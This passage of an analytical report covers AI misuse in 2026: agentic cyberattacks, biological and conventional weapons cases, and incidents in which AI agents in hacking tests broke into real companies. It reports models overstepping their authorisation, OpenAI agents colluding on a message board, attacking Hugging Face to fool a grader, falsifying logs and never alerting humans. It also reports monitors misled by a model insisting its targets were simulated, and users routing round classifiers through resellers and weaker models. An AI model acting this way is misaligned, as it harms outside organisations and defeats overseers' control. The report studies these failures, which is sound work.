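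The Commission caused at least part of that disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution, much as Colonial Pipeline's operator did in 2021. In both cases, the length of the interruption reflects how seriously the victim took the attack more than what the attackers achieved.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly, and that the Commission knew of no ransom demand. The Commission had notified affected individuals, so the attackers probably reached some personal data. The investigation was still open.

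Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not say which tool the attackers had used. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, had identified it as the ARTEX framework. The victim has therefore publicly confirmed that AI was involved, but the only public source for the use of ARTEX is a news report, and there is no official account of who was behind the attack or what they wanted.

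When journalists asked why it had waited four weeks to tell the public, Regnier said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. That is a fair reason to withhold details, but a weaker one for keeping the attack secret. Without POLITICO's story, the public might have waited longer to find out.

### More attacks on old weaknesses

Five days later the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, published its own assessment. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had observed "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents with agentic offensive frameworks. The agency named ARTEX and five other frameworks, and expected the names to keep changing.

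The agency also wrote that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses and that their agents used tools any typical attacker could already get. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Beaumont had made the same point about GTG-1002 a year earlier, arguing that the practical impact on defenders should be zero.

The British agency drew a different conclusion from the same premise. AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 organisations have left some well-known weakness unrepaired. A person who can examine 20 organisations in a week will find one of them:

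20 × 5% = 1

Agents that can examine all 1,000 in the same week will find 50:

1,000 × 5% = 50

The figures are invented, but they show how victims can multiply without anyone discovering a new way to attack. The uplift ratio U would be 50 for the number of weak organisations found, even though the same attacker could have managed each break-in without AI. Organisations that had survived because nobody had got round to looking at them would be less safe, while those that had repaired their weaknesses would be as safe as before.

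The British agency found that the agents are easy to detect because they send many unusual requests. The FBI agreed but thought that the speed of the attacks left defenders little time to respond, and the British agency warned that later frameworks might be harder to detect. David Chismon, a senior technical officer at the British agency, expected attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences were not yet mature.

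This assessment deserves more weight than most of the company reports. The agency hears from victims in many sectors, sells no AI product, and stressed that the attacks were ordinary and preventable. But Martin's account includes no figure for the rise, and publicity about ARTEX may have made victims more likely to suspect AI and report it.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes ARTEX as "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence", so the title does not refer to systems that surpass human beings. The FBI named no victims or suspects.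 Earlier that week CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies.

The FBI recommended that defenders automate basic containment, such as cutting off a stolen account, and have staff review it afterwards. Attackers had saved time in a similar way, by no longer approving each step. The bureau still wanted people to approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026).

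### Attacks and failures with uncertain causes

So many warnings about AI made it easy to suspect AI in any failure. In the days around the FBI's November alert, Microsoft 365 went down, a fault grounded flights across the United States for hours, and customers had trouble using the services of several large banks. The National Security Agency, which conducts US electronic espionage, reported problems with some internal systems.

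*What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking any of this to ARTEX. Technical faults explained several of the failures, but the causes of others remained unclear. Skinner reports that by early December officials had attributed most of the disruptions to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture had reported a cybersecurity incident.

The July 2026 attack on water utilities in Minnesota raised the same problem of attribution. It is evidence about AI only if investigators can show that AI did some of the work. Speed is not enough to show this, because hackers have used fast automatic tools for decades. The most direct proof would be the attacker's instructions to a model, which a utility would not normally have. The attack may change people's view of how well American towns protect their water, but until evidence of AI use appears, it should hardly change their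 view of what AI lets attackers do.

Even when AI clearly took part in an attack, it can be hard to tell who was responsible. Anthropic noted that investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or another well-funded group, but that this no longer works when an individual can get the same skills from a model. There may also be no human attacker to find, as the intrusions by OpenAI's models in July showed.

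### Counting the reports

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger, collects published reports of attacks in which somebody used AI or credibly appears to have. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI did attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

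The third column shows the attacks that AI ran on its own or with partial human direction. In the rest, AI only assisted a person, for instance by writing a deceptive email. Assisted attacks grew by about half, from 67 in 2025 to 98 so far in 2026, while those in the third column grew sixfold. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200 total entries, two and a half times as many as in 2025.

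This fits what Anthropic, Google and the British agency described. But the ledger draws on companies' threat reports, so it cannot serve as a separate check on them. And it counts reports, which depend on more than the number of attacks:

reports = attacks × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody publishes

The number of reports alone can't show whether attacks increased between 2025 and 2026, because the share that came to light may also have changed. If there were 1,000 attacks in 2025, the 80 reports covered 8% of them. The 177 reports in 2026 could mean that there were about 2,200 attacks and 8% still came to light. There could just as well have been 1,000 attacks again, with 17.7% coming to light because more companies were looking for AI and journalists were keener to write about it. The British agency's observation makes some real increase likely, but doesn't show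 how large it was.

The share of attacks in which AI did the work has a similar weakness. Companies are more likely to publish an account of an intrusion by autonomous agents than of a badly translated email fixed with a chatbot, because the intrusion makes a better story. The true share in 2026 was probably well below 45%.

Most misuse is never recorded in the ledger. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study for malicious cyber activity. That is almost three times the number of incidents the ledger had collected from all sources in nearly four years, though the two counts are not directly comparable, because an account does not correspond to a single attack and one person may have several accounts.

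The entries also vary widely in size. The ledger counts each operation as one incident, so a theft that affects thousands of companies can count the same as one phone call in which a swindler imitates someone's voice. It includes many such frauds, which most people would not call hacking. It has an entry for each of the five state groups that OpenAI and Microsoft exposed in February 2024, although neither company had found a significant attack that used the models.

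The compilers write that they will have "missed some and gotten some wrong", and they grade the evidence for each case. About half of the entries, 146, have the top grade, which requires a provider, victim, government or lead investigator to state that AI took part and to have evidence such as the provider's records. In 110 cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred that AI was used from traces such as the style of the code. In the other 33, AI use is only suspected.

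A high grade does not mean that anybody else has checked. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers:

57 ÷ 289 ≈ 20%

Another 201 cases have a single publisher, and the remaining 31 are known only through another incident database. If a company misjudged what AI had done in one of those 201 cases, no second account would reveal the mistake.

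## When AI agents broke into systems unasked, July to September 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems without being told to. The intrusions happened during tests in which people had asked the models to hack practice targets only. Developers run such tests to learn how well a model can hack before they release it, and they usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for attacks. In a common format called "capture the flag", the model has to break into a practice target and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof.

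### Hugging Face

Around 7 July, OpenAI began running a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks of this kind. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The instructions told each agent to break into one piece of software through one particular flaw, and warned that any other method would fail.

For many tasks this was impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, which they should not have been able to do at all. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

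(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report didn't say how many took part, but the company said the figure was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

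Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to work out every flag, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they believed that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the grader so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 attackers, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader that OpenAI used did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

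The agents recognized Hugging Face as a real company outside the test. One wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces as it works, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another wrote that the attack was out of bounds but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. More than 90% of the 533 agents using the board at the time took part.

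A few agents refused. Others objected to particular acts. For example, when one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. None of them alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

The 90% figure applies only to agents that had found the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of the total. Nearly all the others never used the board, so nobody knows what they would have done there.

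Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the other agents, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to finish their assignments. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation came from training its models to work in teams.

#### The damage and the evidence

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. After Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not notice this until 19 July.

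The damage was modest for an attack by 700 agents, but that may have been partly luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why.

OpenAI gave the investigators six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts, and it let them publish findings that embarrassed it. But it set the period they could examine, could remove non-public information, and agreed with them that the quality of its safeguards was outside their scope. The three investigators had far more material than they could read, so they had AI do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not catch it lying about the other agents, but could not rule this out. The count of attackers is probably accurate, because the investigators could trace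 messages back to the agents that wrote them. The breakdown of motives is less certain, because an AI judged the motives and nobody had time to check its judgements closely.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on 30 July, and a longer assessment on 9 September added a fourth. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, although a set-up mistake meant that it did, and put no limits on where it could look for the flag.

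| Model | What people had asked for | What the model wrote about its surroundings | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A flag from a practice machine, which the model accidentally made unreachable | The outside machines belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The name of a user of a fictional company's chat application | The company was real but part of the exercise | Took credentials and several hundred rows of a real company's data; deleted records |
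| Claude Mythos 5 | A break-in at a fictional company | The internet was a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed; entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | A flag from practice machines, which shut down partway through | The internet was a sealed replica, until the model recognised a real company | Broke into one outside organisation's systems and downloaded files |

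Of the first three organisations affected, Anthropic had reached two by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

In July Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were offline, so they had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, "arguably reasonably". By September it had changed its mind and judged that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should make it stop. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

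The new judgement is based on experiments as well as a second reading of the transcripts. Researchers showed each result from Mythos 5's run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign that a system was real in about 1% of its actions.

Mythos 5 does not seem to have simply been mistaken, because stronger evidence that the internet was real did not make it stop more often. Researchers replayed the run from the point where the model settled on its plan, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it remarked that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It gave up the plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live and not a replica, and even then it sometimes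 looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but hardly ever checked whether it had permission to attack it. It touched the company's systems in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that forbade access cut this to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model had reassured Anthropic most in July, because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run was probably luck.

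#### No concealment

Anthropic found that Claude did not try to hide its actions in any of the four cases. In each run, a single copy of the model worked only on its assigned task. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic grader. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

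A model can escape notice without trying to hide anything. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged only about 1% of the actions. This was because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to treat it as simulated too. With the written reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

The finding of no concealment comes from Anthropic, which made the models, though the company has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The finding does not cover a fifth case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

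### Meta and Google

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. Four developers were affected in one summer, so the problem is very unlikely to be limited to one company's models or one badly built test.

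### Misalignment, faulty tests or negligence

Early headlines blamed the models. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fatimah (2026) reported the Hugging Face break-in for the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The blogger Dubach objected in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and wanted to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted.

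There is good evidence that the tests contributed to the break-ins. In at least three of Anthropic's cases, the model looked elsewhere after failing to get the flag from its proper target, much as OpenAI's agents had when their tasks were impossible. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task did not work. When researchers offered the research model a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. A working exit and a properly sealed test would probably have prevented most of this harm.

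But a faulty test can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved very differently in the same one. Anthropic tested eight of its models in a simulated exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the other seven did so in 12% to 39%. The program running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and models that called their surroundings fake were right, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The differences between the models are better evidence, since all eight faced the same provocation. Also, in the British case, nobody had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

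The simulated exercise also helps to interpret the result of Anthropic's July search, which found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low partly because few runs combined an open connection with a task the model could not finish, so it isn't evidence that a model would behave well in most runs that combined the two.

The third explanation is that the companies were careless. OpenAI has admitted to lapses that it had little reason to invent. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also did not run the programs it had for checking its models' reasoning for signs of trouble on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.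 That estimate is for the monitoring it had by late August, after it had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and Anthropic used the same phrase for its own cases. The phrase suits a company in this position because it draws attention to future AI systems and away from the signs its own staff missed in May. The question of whether the failures were legally negligent has since reached the courts.

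Carelessness and misalignment can both be part of the explanation, because a company's decisions during training affect how its models behave. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them was slightly less well aligned in tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

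## Attempts to get help with weapons, 2026

An experiment in the summer of 2025 gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to try some of the work involved in making a virus, about half of them with help from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The experiment tested whether people could do the laboratory work themselves, whereas earlier ones, such as RAND's, had mostly tested whether they could find information or write a plan.

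### The trial with 153 beginners

Most participants were undergraduates from the Boston area. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

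The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the companies' safety classifiers, so the result is better evidence of what they could contribute than RAND's test was.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%):

U = 5.2 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 0.8

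The AI group did slightly worse, but one more success in that group would have closed the gap. If AI made no difference, the AI group would do this well or better by chance about 76% of the time.

Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

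The AI group did better on smaller measures. In a task that involved growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the AI group had a higher completion rate. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely.

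Anthropic's 2025 planning trial had given Opus 4 a U of about 2.5, but it scored written plans, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They do fit what the participants reported. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not have known enough to notice.

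The trial also bears on Brent and McKelvey's argument that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which the organisers had thought would be hard without a teacher. But the other two core tasks were much harder than expected, with or without AI.

The trial left out some problems that real attackers would face: setting up a laboratory, getting the materials without attracting attention, and combining the separate steps into one project. AI might help with some of these too, so the trial could overstate or understate its contribution. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the organisers had registered their main measure in advance, so nobody could switch to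 a more favourable one later.

The biggest limitation is the age of the models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case, partly because models were improving and people were getting better at using them. Their participants mainly asked questions and then did everything themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how agents could take over some of the work by choosing specialised biological software, running it and interpreting the results. It cites a June 2026 RAND assessment which found that agents could already do the first parts of this work.

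The Forum thinks such agents could let beginners do things that used to require training, and let experts design threats that would otherwise be impractical. It calls these concerns preliminary and bases them on conversations with experts, not on measurements of what people achieved. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what an expert could do with an agent in late 2026.

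### Five cases involving working scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes five biological cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had ever published evidence of this kind about its own service. It did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger.

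| Users and setting | Subject | Claude's contribution, according to Anthropic | What the classifiers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists using a reseller's platform; work planned at a military research institute | Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Later, help with editing research documents | Every exchange about the original grant application |
| A researcher outside the US, in a credible institutional setting | Bird flu | Mainly clerical help with data and with planning studies | Work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones |
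| A reseller's customer; work planned at a state-linked disease laboratory | Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application in about an hour | Nothing |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Animal venoms | Research and software with a stated medical aim | Very little |
| A researcher in a national programme | Toxins | Research help and quarterly progress reports | Very little |

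The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research on a virus that could have helped develop vaccines but could also have made the virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the application gave the impression that civilians would do the work, although it was to take place at a military institute.

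Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed government authorities and other AI companies.

The platform's operator returned within days. The platform then began sending other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped to edit documents from the chikungunya project, which led Anthropic to infer that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifiers had blocked every exchange about the original application, but the project continued. Combs reported in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* that Anthropic said it had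 disrupted every operation in the report, though it disrupted this one only briefly.

In the second case, the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked this work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic describes as part of its weakest class. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and much lower than a stronger model would have provided. Of the five cases, this one is the best evidence that safeguards can reduce the help a determined expert gets.

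Anthropic found that the bird flu plan was in its "very early phases", but took the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes developing the knowledge and materials to make viruses with greater pandemic potential. It based this conclusion partly on the labels of data files, which suggested that the research group probably had the virus itself. The inference is reasonable, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

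#### An application written in an hour

The orthopoxvirus case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A reseller's customer had it write an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers did not intervene, because the application was explicitly about making a virus less harmful. Anthropic pointed out that the same knowledge could be equally useful to someone trying to make a virus more harmful.

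It is difficult to say how much uplift this was, and Anthropic gave no figure. Suppose a scientist would otherwise have spent 40 hours on the application. For that task alone:

U = 40 ÷ 1 = 40

If the whole project would have taken 2,000 hours, it now takes 1,961:

U = 2,000 ÷ 1,961 ≈ 1.02

These numbers are invented, but they show how a huge gain on one task can add very little to the project. Counting hours could also understate Claude's contribution, because a good hypothesis may be worth more than the time it saves.

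Anthropic said that in the last two cases its classifiers had let most of the work through by design. They were meant to keep beginners from getting information about known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, while these researchers were investigating new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. The stated aim of the venom researcher's programme was to develop painkillers and other treatments.

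The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The researcher may have had something to hide, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague so that competitors can't copy it. Anthropic closed the accounts in both cases because the users were in countries where it does not offer its service, so it did not have to decide whether the research was harmful.

#### How common such work is

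Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with the institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. This is the closest the report comes to describing the wider activity from which Anthropic chose its cases. The search can't show how common dangerous research is, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 efforts were worrying and left out everyone else who uses Claude for biology.

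Anthropic wrote that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of significant dual-use research linked to states of concern, whose researchers routinely evade its restrictions. The cases support the second claim fairly well, if Anthropic's account can be trusted. Five projects used Claude despite the company's restrictions, and Anthropic saw a connection with a state or its military in four of them. It published no such link for the fifth, which involved bird flu.

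However, trying to access Claude is not evidence of a weapons programme. Scientists in those countries have the same reasons as scientists elsewhere to want a good AI model, and most of them would have to break Anthropic's rules to use Claude even for cancer research.

### Why screening the questions is not enough

A classifier mainly evaluates what a person writes, and in dual-use research, two people with opposite aims may write the same thing. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a virologist is doing legitimate work. If a vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher are equally likely to ask a particular question, the question leaves those odds unchanged. A better classifier can't solve this problem, because the question doesn't contain the information it would need.

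A stated wish to kill people would make it much more likely that a user intends harm, but skilled attackers are unlikely to write one. Anthropic argues that open malice therefore often suggests an unsophisticated attacker. Competent attackers know that AI companies are watching, so they describe their work as ordinary science and may spread it over many conversations. Screening for obvious threats will mostly catch people who would have struggled to carry them out. This is still worthwhile because even an incompetent attacker can hurt people, but the accounts it catches will not be representative of everyone seeking help with weapons.

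The researchers may not know the purpose of their own work either. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became the programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only after promotion into an inner circle. If a scientist who did not know the truth had described their intentions to a chatbot, even a complete and honest account would have been reassuring.

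Blocking all the relevant biology would stop the weapons researcher, but in Anthropic's 30-day search it would also have obstructed many ordinary projects to stop a few that might be dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it needs to know who the user is and where they work, and to keep enough records to recognise misuse over time. It wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only through trusted-access programmes, in which a provider checks users before relaxing restrictions for them. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests starting with trusted users before opening such tools to more people.

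Checking users would have helped with the anonymous accounts in Anthropic's cases. It would help less with a state programme that employs respectable scientists at real institutions, as Biopreparat did. A provider would then have to judge the institution and its government, a task better suited to an intelligence service than a software company.

### Reactions to the biological cases

Some of the reaction went much further than the report. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quoted Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Weber called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic had not called any of the users weapons developers, and its employee Jacob Klein told Volz, "What we don't know is if the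 research was meant to be weaponised."

Weber may have based this partly on other knowledge. He said that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing prohibited biological weapons, and he wanted to deny their researchers access to such models. If he is right, research at a military institute in one of those countries would be more suspicious than it looks on its own. But Anthropic did not say which countries the cases came from, so readers can't tell whether this reasoning applies.

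Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, thought the report gave real-world support to fears that "bad actors" were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both Monarez and Weber saw the report before its release. Their experience gives their opinions weight, but Volz does not say that they examined Anthropic's records or independently confirmed the cases.

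Combs also quoted an unnamed X user who had the opposite reaction, complaining that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking meaningful questions. This is only one person's post, but the complaint is largely correct. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of its hacking cases, but for the biological cases it withheld the facts another scientist would need to assess the danger, in some cases including the specific agents and techniques.

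Anthropic had good reasons to withhold the details. They could help someone do harm, and naming a scientist who turned out to be innocent could ruin or endanger that person. The government authorities and AI companies that received its findings on the chikungunya case are better able to confirm that case, but they have published nothing about it that would help the public.

The company also had interests of its own. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) noted that it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly. Even so, Anthropic admitted failures that it would have had little reason to invent for publicity: a banned operator had returned within days, and Opus 5 had written a whole application without setting off the classifiers.

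### Rockets, drones and other conventional weapons

The same report includes six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The purpose was much less in doubt in most of these cases, since someone designing software to guide a missile is working on a weapon.

The Yemen-based group had three missile programmes, one of them for a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It used Claude Code in place of software engineers. According to Anthropic, the safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, partly because its members hid what the software was for. Anthropic did not identify the group, but Volz wrote that the context points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia.

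The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed. Within hours, its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever got a weapon into service. The failure is weak evidence of the quality of Claude's work, because a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to its software. The group's quick return to Claude does suggest that it depended on Claude's help. But by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude, so it may have kept much of what it had gained.

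A small team in Russia, whose members Anthropic thinks were freelancers, developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real hardware. A user in China built software for planning attacks on air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario. Another Chinese user worked on a system to intercept torpedoes and on a technical proposal for it of more than 200 pages. The remaining two cases involved buying restricted goods for Russian customers and collecting public information about foreign energy weapons.

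Anthropic found that the people developing weapons already had the hardware and relevant expertise. Claude saved them from having to hire programmers or write long documents. This help is more like the uplift in the hacking cases than the kind people fear, in which AI teaches a beginner to make a weapon. But replacing engineers could matter a great deal to an armed group that can't easily recruit them. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers to detect weapons development and work on powerful explosives.

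### Accounts that OpenAI closed without telling the authorities

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and some had received detailed answers. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to people who spoke to the newspaper.

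Several other outlets covered the story, but they all repeated the Journal's investigation, and they differ on the dates. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* dates them from that summer onwards. The Journal relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies, who could know about such accounts. OpenAI also seems to have accepted the outline of the story, because it told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons.

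The report is good evidence that people asked these questions and that OpenAI's safeguards sometimes failed, but it does not show that hundreds of people were planning attacks. Some may have been curious, writing a thriller or testing the chatbot. The trial with beginners also suggests that accurate instructions are far from enough to produce a working weapon, although making some poisons may take much less laboratory skill than making a virus.

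The evidence covers only OpenAI. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) mentions similar attempts with other companies' chatbots, but it was unclear whether the people making them meant harm or were testing the systems. The report does not say that those companies closed accounts and kept quiet. Anthropic says that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but it specifically mentions informing governments about only the first of its five biological cases.

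OpenAI told the Journal that it refers questions to the police when it judges that they point to a credible danger in the real world. American federal law did not require it to report any of them. Reporting everyone would have had costs too. Suppose 300 people asked and 1% of them planned to hurt somebody. The police would receive the names of three dangerous people and 297 others:

300 × 1% = 3

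Investigating 100 people to find one who is plotting a biological attack might be well worth it. But it would make some researchers and worried parents afraid to ask ordinary questions about poisons. OpenAI has not published how it decides which cases are credible, so outsiders can't tell whether it struck a sensible balance or missed people it should have reported.

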